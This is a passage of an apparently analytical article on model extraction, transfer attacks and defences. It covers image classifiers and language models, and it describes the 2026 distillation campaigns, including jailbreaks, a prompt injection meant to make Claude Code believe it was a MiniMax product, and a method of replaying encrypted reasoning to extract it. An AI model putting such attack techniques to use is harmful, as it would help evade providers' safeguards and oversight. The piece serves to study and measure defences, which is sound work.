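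Providers also limit how fast customers can send queries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* distinguishes the number of queries an attack needs from the number that outside limits allow. If a service allows 10,000 queries a day, a million-query extraction delays the first attack by 100 days, while the direct attack with full probabilities produces almost one example a day from the start. An attacker with a deadline may prefer the direct attack even if it needs more queries in total. If the target allows no trial queries at all, only a public surrogate is useful. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) give the example in *SoK* of malware that has to get past a victim's detector the attacker cannot test.

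Target models also change, so a copy of last month's model may give weaker attacks on this month's, whereas a direct attack always uses the current one. If the provider makes a large enough change before the attacker passes the break-even point, the attacker has to repeat at least part of the extraction.

The formula applies to attacks that need a separate search for every image. It doesn't apply to patterns that work on many images, such as those from CLIP, because the attacker could run one search and reuse the result.

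### Combining a surrogate with queries

Attackers can also combine these methods. Suya and colleagues, who surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers, describe two ways. The attacker can use a surrogate to give a direct attack a better starting point or narrow its search. The attacker can also use the target's answers to improve the surrogates, either by retraining them, which is a small-scale form of extraction, or by giving more weight to the ones that work. The survey also found that some papers claimed to beat older methods only because they had given those methods less access. When Suya and colleagues added surrogates to one of these weak baselines, the paper's claim no longer held.

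In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) use surrogates to guide attacks on services that return only labels. The attacker picks a direction and measures how far the original image has to move that way before its label changes. The attacker then looks for the direction in which this distance is shortest, testing small random changes to the direction and a change suggested by the surrogate's gradient. One version of the method weights that suggestion by how well it works on the target, so a bad surrogate does little harm to the attack. They report that their attacks need fewer queries than 11 other methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) adds similar guidance from one or several surrogates to a faster search.

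The geometry behind this method also shows what a surrogate is worth in queries. The best gradient estimate an attacker can form from k random directions in d dimensions has an average squared cosine of k/d with the true gradient. A surrogate whose gradient has cosine α with the target's is therefore as good as about

k = α²·d

random directions. For an image with 150,528 values, a cosine of 0.1 is worth about 1,500 directions at each step, and each direction takes at least one query. A cosine of 0.01 is worth only 15. If extraction raised the cosine from 0.1 to 0.2, the surrogate would be worth about 6,000 directions. Attackers normally settle for much rougher estimates, so they would gain mainly by taking fewer steps.

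Other methods use surrogates less directly. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes BASES, which uses the target's answers to adjust the weights given to several surrogates, and TREMBA, which searches among the outputs of a generator trained on surrogates. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which learns from surrogates what successful perturbations tend to look like, then uses queries to the target to adjust part of what it has learned.

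No published test appears to give all three routes the same target, perturbation limit and query budget. Chistyakova and Pautov's ImageNet test comes closest for extraction and direct attacks, and there the copy mainly allowed smaller changes. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) compares an unmodified surrogate with one that the attacker brings closer to the target through queries. For patterns that work on many images, the queries improved the result by 5.1%, which suggests that partial extraction has a modest benefit when the starting surrogate is already good.

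Combined attacks also make full extraction harder to justify. Xu and colleagues report that starting a direct attack from their CLIP pattern reduced the number of queries it needed by nearly 80%. The same reduction in the illustration's 11,550-query attack would raise the break-even point from 430 images to about 2,150.

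## Whether defences stop the second attack

The owner of a target model can try to make it harder to fool or harder to copy. A model that is harder to fool should resist attacks from any source. Making it harder to copy helps only against attacks developed on a stolen copy, since attackers can still use a public model as a surrogate or search for adversarial inputs by querying the target directly.

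### Training on other models' adversarial examples

The usual way to make a model harder to fool is adversarial training, which looks for parameters that keep the average loss low even after the worst permitted change δ to each input:

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Finding the worst change exactly is impractical, so developers approximate it by attacking the model as it trains. For large image sets, they at first computed each attack with a single gradient step to save time. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a model trained this way can reach a low loss without becoming robust. The loss surface curves so sharply near each image that the gradient poorly predicts which changes will raise the loss, so the training attacks are weak. This is another case of the gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues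 described.

Ensemble adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples, some of which are made on other, already trained networks. The model can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs with ε = 16/256. The table gives the share of images each network got wrong. The last column gives this share for the most effective of 20 attacks made on networks not used in the training.

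| Network and training | Unaltered images | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
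| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Plain adversarial training was a weaker defence than it appeared. When the attacker took a small random step before the gradient step, the white-box error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet lost only about 7 percentage points of accuracy to the worst transfer attack. It also ranked first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences.

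Tramèr and colleagues also prove that resistance to the training attacks extends to future attacks, provided these are not much stronger on average. Stronger ones soon appeared. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, found that defended networks rely on different parts of an image from ordinary networks, so an attack tuned to an ordinary network's regions tends to miss. They optimised each perturbation for many slightly shifted versions of the image at once. This is nearly equivalent to blurring the gradient with a fixed kernel W:

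x' = x + ε·sign(W ∗ ∇L)

Their best attack fooled eight defences, including three ensemble-trained networks, 82% of the time on average, using transfer alone.

Later attacks need only one surrogate. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) reports success rates of 75.2% and 72.6% on two ensemble-trained Inception networks, compared with 43.1% and 42.1% for an older momentum-based attack. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025) reports that adding a one-degree rotation to an existing attack raised its success rate on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet from 38.1% to about 58%.

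Adversarial training still gives some protection. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), the best attack succeeded 60.9% of the time on an adversarially trained network and between 90.6% and 98.8% of the time on seven undefended ones. The weakest attack of the same type succeeded 40.3% of the time on the adversarially trained network, so that network probably misclassifies many of these images even when the attack contributes little. The best attack's success rate was about 21 points higher than the weakest's on that network, compared with 75 points higher on an undefended vision transformer.

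### Copying a hardened model

The attacks on ensemble-trained networks used surrogates trained without any information from the target. Tramèr and colleagues left attacks that query the target for later work. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy.

They trained classifiers of digits, house numbers and small photographs, with and without adversarial examples. They then extracted copies with Knockoff Nets, the method that queries the target with unrelated pictures. The table shows how often the copies of the house-number classifiers agreed with their targets:

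| Target's training | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 72.0% | 84.8% |
| One-step attack, ε = 0.10 | 63.4% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step attack, ε = 0.15 | 61.9% | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Iterative attack, ε = 0.10 | 65.8% | 76.8% | 86.3% |
| Iterative attack, ε = 0.15 | 63.3% | 75.3% | 85.5% |

Each copy's accuracy was within a point of its agreement with the target. Hardening the target raised agreement by up to 8 points with 15,000 queries, but by at most 2.5 points with 50,000. Khaled and colleagues, who give no margins of error, summarise the effect as up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement of copies made from an unhardened target. For house numbers, the largest ratio is 1.14.

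They also report, in charts that don't give the values, that copies of hardened targets were about as robust as the targets themselves and more robust than copies of ordinary targets. Their explanation implies that they made the adversarial examples on the target and tried them on the copy, but an attacker needs examples that transfer from the copy to the target. An attacker would search on the copy with white-box access, and might well find adversarial examples that this test missed.

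Khaled and colleagues did not test attacks made on the copies against the targets. In the first-order formula, hardening shrinks the target's gradient, which weakens attacks from any surrogate. But if the copy is more faithful, its gradient may align better with the target's, which would strengthen them. Suppose hardening cuts the target's gradient to a third while the cosine between the two gradients rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The attack then has 0.4/0.3 × 1/3, or 44%, of its former effect, so the owner is still better off.

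The most direct evidence comes from Papernot and colleagues, who hardened a digit classifier at ε = 0.3. Attacks of the same size from an extracted copy almost never fooled it. They generated new adversarial examples at every training step, whereas Khaled and colleagues made theirs in advance and added them to the training set. Khaled and colleagues' targets lost no accuracy on ordinary images, unlike the ensemble-trained networks, and may have been only lightly hardened.

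If a copy inherits robustness, the effect on its attacks is hard to predict. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used ten defended CIFAR-10 models of varying robustness as surrogates. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred was between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction.

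### A useless copy that still produced attacks

Owners can also try to stop extraction while it is happening. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) measured how such a defence affects the copy and the attacks made with it. Their detector, VarDetect, compares a customer's latest 100 queries with the target's training images and blocks the account if the two sets differ too much, leaving the attacker with only the answers received before the block. Unlike PRADA, it can recognise extraction that uses unrelated photographs.

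The table compares these copies with copies made from 100,000 unblocked queries. Transfer is the share of attacks made on the copy that succeed on the target.

| Target and queries | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, VarDetect | Transfer, no defence | Transfer, VarDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Papernot's method | 84.7% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 63.1% |
| Clothing, unrelated photographs | 79.6% | 10.0% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
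| Traffic signs, Papernot's method | 90.4% | 54.1% | 80.8% | 68.5% |
| Traffic signs, unrelated photographs | 85.7% | 7.4% | 94.6% | 31.2% |
| House numbers, Papernot's method | 71.1% | 41.4% | 82.3% | 53.5% |
| House numbers, unrelated photographs | 81.9% | 15.4% | 91.3% | 24.2% |

The clothing classifier has ten classes, so a copy with 10.0% accuracy is no better than guessing. Attacks built on that copy still fooled the target 56.7% of the time. Pal and colleagues don't state the size of the perturbations or test random noise, so it's unclear how much the copy contributed. If noise alone would have fooled the target 55% of the time, VarDetect removed nearly all of the copy's contribution. If noise would have succeeded only 5% of the time, the copy was still a serious threat. In another test, on house numbers, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy from 53% to 37%, but the share of attacks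 that transferred rose from 40% to 50%.

A defence can lower a copy's accuracy and fidelity without reducing transfer, because an attack depends on where the copy's boundaries lie, not on which labels it puts on either side. Imagine a service that sorts pictures into cats and dogs but reverses every answer. A copy trained on those answers would disagree with the real classifier on every picture, yet its boundary would be in the same place. Any change that carried a picture across the copy's boundary would also change the real classifier's answer. A milder defence can also spoil a copy's answers while leaving much of its boundary intact. For example, random noise in the answers may partly average out during training, as results from He and colleagues suggest.

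Attacks transfer reliably from a near-perfect copy. When Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks' weights directly, attacks made on the recovered networks always worked on the originals. A defence that prevents such exact recovery may still leave the attacker with a useful copy.

### Ten defences for language models

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent test of defences. It compared six ways of extracting a language model and ten defences. The attacker sees only text and can send 1,000 queries in the main tests. To compare attacks, the benchmark used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the target and one with 8 billion as the copy. To compare defences, it used Qwen models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters.

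Three of the extraction methods train the copy directly on the target's answers. SeqKD sends a fixed list of questions, Model Leeching puts questions into templates and keeps only the answer itself, and QEDKS generates follow-up questions. The other three, LoRD, SODA and GAD, also use the copy's own answers, for example by training the copy to prefer the target's answer to its own.

The copies scored between 55.8% and 61.1% on average across six public tests. Model Leeching had almost the highest score, 61.05%, but its answers resembled the target's least, with a similarity score of 0.073 compared with 0.349 for QEDKS. More queries hardly improved the copies' scores. SeqKD, for example, scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. Most of the copies' ability probably came from the public model that the attacker started with, though the results don't include that model's scores before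 training.

The team tested the defences against two or three of the extraction methods:

| Type of defence | Methods | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious queries | MMD, SEAT, PRADA | MMD and SEAT caught every batch from QEDKS but at most 5% from SeqKD; PRADA caught at most 5% from either |
| Altering answers to spoil training | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | The copy's accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points, and rose in two of nine tests |
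| Watermarking answers | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | Copies did not consistently show the mark |
| Fingerprinting the model | DuFFin | Copies scored above supposedly unrelated models in only 2 of 12 comparisons |

The detectors judged queries in batches of 50. QEDKS's generated questions stood out from normal traffic, while SeqKD's were mostly real users' prompts and looked like ordinary use. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the team tested only four batches of harmless queries.

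None of these experiments tested transfer attacks. Liu and colleagues measured how capable the copies were, how closely their wording matched the target's, how much they repeated themselves, and whether a detector recognised them. Similar wording on ordinary prompts doesn't show whether the same jailbreaks work on both models. Neither does a 3.5-point drop in test accuracy, since jailbreaks found on Angell and colleagues' student models transferred better after the students learned from harmless answers. The benchmark already includes copies made with and without each defence, and its targets are open models, so researchers could search for jailbreaks on both kinds of copy and try the strongest on the target.

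### Why proving theft doesn't stop an attack

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers. In the Radioactivity tests, a secret key and the preceding words select a quarter of the vocabulary each time the model chooses a word. The service adds 2 to the logits of the selected words, which multiplies their odds against the other words by about 7 (e²). A copy trained on this text may pick up a slight preference for the same words, which the owner can later test for. A fingerprint test such as DuFFin leaves the model's answers unchanged and checks how often a suspect model gives the same answers as the target to a set of test questions.

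Neither the Radioactivity test nor DuFFin was reliable as proof in the benchmark. For a QEDKS copy trained on watermarked answers, the Radioactivity test gave a probability of about 1 in 40 million that such a strong preference would arise by chance. It gave almost the same figure for a copy trained on unmarked answers, so an owner who relied on it could have made a false accusation. DuFFin gave its highest score to a Qwen model that belonged to the same family as the target but had not been extracted from it.

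Even a test that always identified a watermarked copy would not prevent attacks from transferring to the original. Watermarks are meant to leave the model's answers as useful as before, and in the main experiments they changed the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attacker can therefore prepare attacks on a marked copy as easily as on an unmarked one.

The owner also needs access to the suspect model, or at least to its output. A thief who sells the copy has to provide this access, so watermarks and fingerprints may deter commercial theft. An attacker who wants the copy only to prepare an attack can keep it private and delete it afterwards. The attack sent to the target need not contain any of the watermarked text.

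Liu and colleagues tested whether thieves could remove a watermark by translating the answers into French and back before training. The translation lowered the copies' accuracy by 5 to 11 points. An attacker who never releases the copy has no reason to give up that accuracy to remove the watermark.

### Measuring what the defence removes

A test of a defence should report how often attacks made on the copy succeed against the target, with and without the defence. It should also report the success rate from a similar surrogate that never learned from the target's answers, because blocking extraction can't prevent those attacks. If these three rates are T_none, T_defence and T_public, the defence removes this share of the uplift from extraction:

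(T_none − T_defence) / (T_none − T_public)

Wallace and colleagues' translation defence removed (38.0 − 27.0) / (38.0 − 11.5), or 42%, of the uplift, if separately trained networks are used as a rough stand-in for the public surrogate. The defence would seem to have removed all of the uplift if it were judged only by how closely the copy's translations matched the target's, because they matched less closely than those of two independent networks match each other.

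For images, the test also needs the perturbation size and the success rate of random noise, which would have shown how dangerous Pal and colleagues' ruined copies were. A defence's lowest accuracy matters as well as its average, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. In the final round of the 2017 competition, the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy under attack but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. Another entry, which randomly changed each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network, never fell below 53.6%.

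A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it and adapts to it. When only 5% of an attacker's queries to the clothing classifier were suspicious, VarDetect missed the extraction at the stricter of two thresholds that let ordinary customers through. Diluting the suspicious queries this way takes 20 times as many queries in total, which the attacker may be able to afford at a fraction of a cent each.

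## Why model theft is a security problem, and what the 2026 campaigns show

A company has a commercial problem when a competitor copies its model. It has a security problem as well if someone can use the copy to attack the original. The argument that they can has four steps:

1. The attacker holds the copy's parameters, and so has white-box access to a model that behaves partly like the target.
2. The attacker can search for attacks on the copy for as long as they can pay for computing time. The target's provider doesn't see the search, so it can't slow it down or close the attacker's account.
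3. Some of the attacks also work on the target, and they do so more often than attacks from a public surrogate would.
4. Keeping a model confidential therefore prevents some attacks, and extraction removes part of that protection.

If attacks from a public surrogate worked just as well, the owner would be equally exposed whether or not anyone had copied the model.

Wallace and colleagues' results for Google's translation service give a rough idea of how much protection extraction removes. Their attacks succeeded about 88% of the time on the copy and 17.5% or 22% of the time on the service. Attacks from a network trained without Google's answers succeeded on the service 8.8% of the time. If Google's own model is as easy to fool as the copy, an attacker with its actual parameters would also succeed about 88% of the time. On that assumption, secrecy protected Google against about 79 percentage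 points of attack success, and extraction recovered 9 to 13 of those points. The case for treating model theft as a security problem is therefore much stronger when the thief takes the parameter files than when the thief trains a copy on the model's answers.

Step 2 matters more when providers watch their users closely. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safety systems block, as Clubic reports in *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The charge is meant to make repeated extraction attempts expensive. But if it also applies to failed jailbreaks, it gives attackers more reason to test them on a copy, where failures use only computing time and can't lead to a ban.

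### Objections to the argument

A stolen copy can add little when a public surrogate already works well. Xu and colleagues' image attacks on commercial models, for example, often succeeded using only the public model CLIP. A stolen copy can add more where public models are poor, as with Nepali translation, or where the target has peculiarities that public data don't reveal. Proofpoint's email filter may have had such peculiarities, though nobody tested this.

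Secrecy is also a weak defence in general. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. If the key leaks, the owner can replace it in seconds. A neural network has no such key. Its weaknesses are spread through all its parameters, and the owner may have to retrain it to change them. Papernot and colleagues showed the danger of relying on secrecy when they attacked models with masked gradients, which were easy to fool once the attacker had a copy. An attacker with enough queries can also search for adversarial inputs directly on the target, without a copy.

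This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone. Secrecy is still a partial defence, because it can make adversarial attacks slower and more expensive, and no one yet knows how to train a large model that resists them all.

The last objection is that a language-model service often has filters outside the model, which an attacker doesn't obtain by copying the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of jailbreaks from a public surrogate and 20% from an extracted copy work on the model itself, and that a filter misses 5% of the working jailbreaks in both groups. The success rates against the whole service are then 0.5% and 1%. The copy still doubles the attacker's chances, but it adds only half a percentage point to the success rate instead of 10. Even with the copy, the attacker must send about 100 prompts for each success, and the provider can see all of them.

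The filter may not stay completely hidden. If the service returns a refusal whenever the filter blocks something, a copy trained on the service's responses can learn some of the filter's behaviour along with the model's. An attacker can also train a separate copy of the filter if they can see enough of its verdicts.

### How official catalogues link theft to later attacks

MITRE's ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the Proofpoint case, lists model extraction in two places, depending on the attacker's purpose. The entry under "exfiltration" covers extracting a model to avoid paying for queries or to steal intellectual property. The entry under attack preparation covers training a "proxy" by replicating the target, and a separate entry covers transferring adversarial examples from the proxy to the target. This is close to Jagielski and colleagues' distinction between theft and reconnaissance.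 ATLAS also lists public pretrained models as proxies, so under its classification a transfer attack doesn't require theft.

The US standards institute NIST says in the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that extraction is often a step towards other attacks rather than a goal in itself. NIST reasons that an attacker who knows a model's architecture and weights can use stronger white-box methods, so preventing extraction can also prevent later attacks. That reasoning applies to the rare cases in which an attacker recovers the actual weights, as Jagielski and colleagues did for small networks. An attacker who trains a copy on the target's answers learns only the copy's weights, and many attacks developed on the copy will fail on the target.

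OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has made the subject less prominent. Its first list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, from 2023, had a separate entry for model theft. OWASP warned there that an attacker could use a stolen model to test adversarial inputs unnoticed and prepare prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The 2025 list moved extraction into "unbounded consumption", an entry mainly about excessive use of a service and the resulting costs. The new entry still mentions "shadow models" but focuses more on stolen intellectual property.

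The three catalogues explain how theft could lead to an attack, but they don't estimate how often it does or how much more useful a stolen copy is to an attacker than a public model.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from Claude, its own model, without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. The post gives separate figures for each company:

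| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in multi-step tasks, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in multi-step tasks |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

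The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a campaign that sent Google's Gemini over 100,000 requests, and a memo in which OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was copying American models. In a White House memo in April, the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. He wrote that the operators used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, as ASIS International reports in *Distillation AI Systems*.

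In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), three US security agencies, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. They allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

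On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to obtain its models' "protected reasoning", the record a model produces while working through a task. OpenAI withholds most of this record from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped that activity by 28 July.

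Users sent an average of four requests each over the two days. Detectors such as PRADA and VarDetect, which examine one customer's queries at a time and need about 100 of them, would have had too little data. A provider has to compare requests across accounts to notice a campaign like this.

As Tom's Hardware explains in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI sends the model's reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with each later request. Without breaking the encryption, the operators moved these blocks into other conversations and asked a model to write out their contents. In an August paper, independent researchers had used a similar method against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, giving a stronger model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. The researchers' method stopped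 working after the three companies acknowledged their report.

### What the accused deny and what outsiders can check

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. It said that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

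Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but the agencies write that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a later accusation by Anthropic.

The ministry is right that distillation is a common technique, and Anthropic says the same in its February post. The dispute is over whether the companies had permission and whether they hid who they were. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such evidence could identify a customer, but outsiders can't check it because the post doesn't include the underlying records.

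OpenAI gave less support for its own attribution. It linked a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but said it did not know whether everyone involved was working together. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence and declined to provide any "for security reasons". OpenAI also described the attempts as "not necessarily successful", so the number of requests doesn't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

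Some details in the agencies' advisory are questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI allows anyone to download and use, so training on its answers would not be theft. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every item on the lists as established.

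### Lost advantage, missing safeguards and attacks on the original

All these accounts describe a loss of competitive advantage. The agencies write that distillation reduces the Chinese companies' development times and costs and threatens US technological leadership. Anthropic adds that distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips, because it lets companies copy abilities they would otherwise need more chips to develop. How much the companies gain is less certain, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the core question.

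Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the protections that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of an attacker who copies a model's cyber skills and uses the copy for attacks that the original would have refused to help with. This is a security harm, but it falls on the victims of those cyberattacks and doesn't require any adversarial attack to transfer back to OpenAI's model.

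In a similar example from October, Anthropic accused Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, of extracting cyber abilities from American models for its GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports in *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has used a copy from these campaigns to attack the original model. Anthropic's February post does not mention attacks developed on a copy and then used on Claude. The agencies don't warn of such attacks in the advisory's summary or three main recommendations. News coverage of OpenAI's September report and Anthropic's October announcement doesn't describe any.

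The campaigns included attacks on the original models, but these came before the copying or served another purpose, and they did not require an extracted copy. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models to obtain the reasoning they wanted to train on. The agencies also say that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, believe it was a MiniMax product.

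The lack of reported transfer attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. An attacker would have searched for adversarial prompts on their own computers, and the provider would have received only the finished ones. If the provider caught one, it would have no obvious way to tell whether the attacker had developed it on a copy, on a public model or by trial and error.

The accused companies also had little reason to attack Claude, since they wanted models to sell or release. But once a company releases a distilled model's weights, anyone can use the model as a surrogate, including people who have never queried the original. Many leading Chinese models, including Kimi, have open weights. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, an attacker may be able to download a better surrogate for Claude than an ordinary open model. Anyone who objects that good public surrogates already exist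 would then be describing, in part, a result of earlier extraction.

Angell and colleagues found that training on harmless answers improves transfer, which makes this plausible, but there are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Each of their student models learned from one target, while the agencies allege that Moonshot used answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies also wanted coding and reasoning abilities, not Claude's way of refusing harmful requests.

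A copy with fewer safeguards is more dangerous to use directly but less useful for finding jailbreaks, which is why Angell and colleagues added refusals to their training data. An attacker with the weights could do the same. Prompt injections may not need that step, since many trick a model into following the wrong instructions without asking for anything it was trained to refuse. The campaigns' emphasis on tool use could make the copies more useful for preparing prompt injections, but the accounts of the campaigns include no test of this.

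Researchers could test both possibilities on open models without access to the companies' records. They could develop one set of jailbreaks and prompt injections on an open model allegedly trained on Claude's answers, and another set on an open model of similar ability that was not. Under an agreement with Anthropic, they could then compare how often each set works on Claude. Differences in architecture and other training data would still make the result harder to interpret.

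### What the countermeasures protect

On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, though it called the evidence "early". *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says this claim is based on distillers now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". The figure therefore covers Claude's written-out reasoning but not necessarily its final answers.

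Anthropic made it harder to move reasoning between accounts, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and introduced bans, usage limits and charges for blocked queries. It says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, and that it gave up significant revenue by turning away the distillers' traffic. Clubic reports that the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the methods will work against new techniques. It also reports that some developers had to change their software because of the new restrictions.

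OpenAI reports a similar improvement. It tested whether automated attacks that adapted to the defences could recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. On average, the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI ran this test itself too, and both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements.

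Protecting the reasoning makes sense if the aim is to stop competitors copying a model's abilities, because reasoning traces contain steps that the final answer omits. It may do much less against transfer attacks. Angell and colleagues needed no hidden reasoning to train their student models, only ordinary answers to at most about 52,000 harmless instructions. Even if Anthropic's 99% figure applied to all exchanges, a campaign as large as the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February would still yield 160,000, about three times as many as they used.

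In an internal study, OpenAI trained several student models from the same pretrained model, some on only what users normally see and others on the teacher model's exact reasoning as well, and compared their cyber abilities. Testing jailbreaks found on each student against the teacher would show whether training on the hidden reasoning also improves transfer. Running the same test with jailbreaks found on the pretrained model would give a baseline for attacks developed on a public model.

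The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, which does affect final answers, but they warn that the Chinese companies check the quality of answers to detect such changes. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, altering the translations reduced the transfer of attacks, but copying the model still gave attackers an advantage.

A provider can alter or block answers only when it suspects the customer asking for them. But some developers buy records of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts, Tom's Hardware reports. The provider has no reason to suspect those customers of distillation, and it can't recall the answers once they have been sold.
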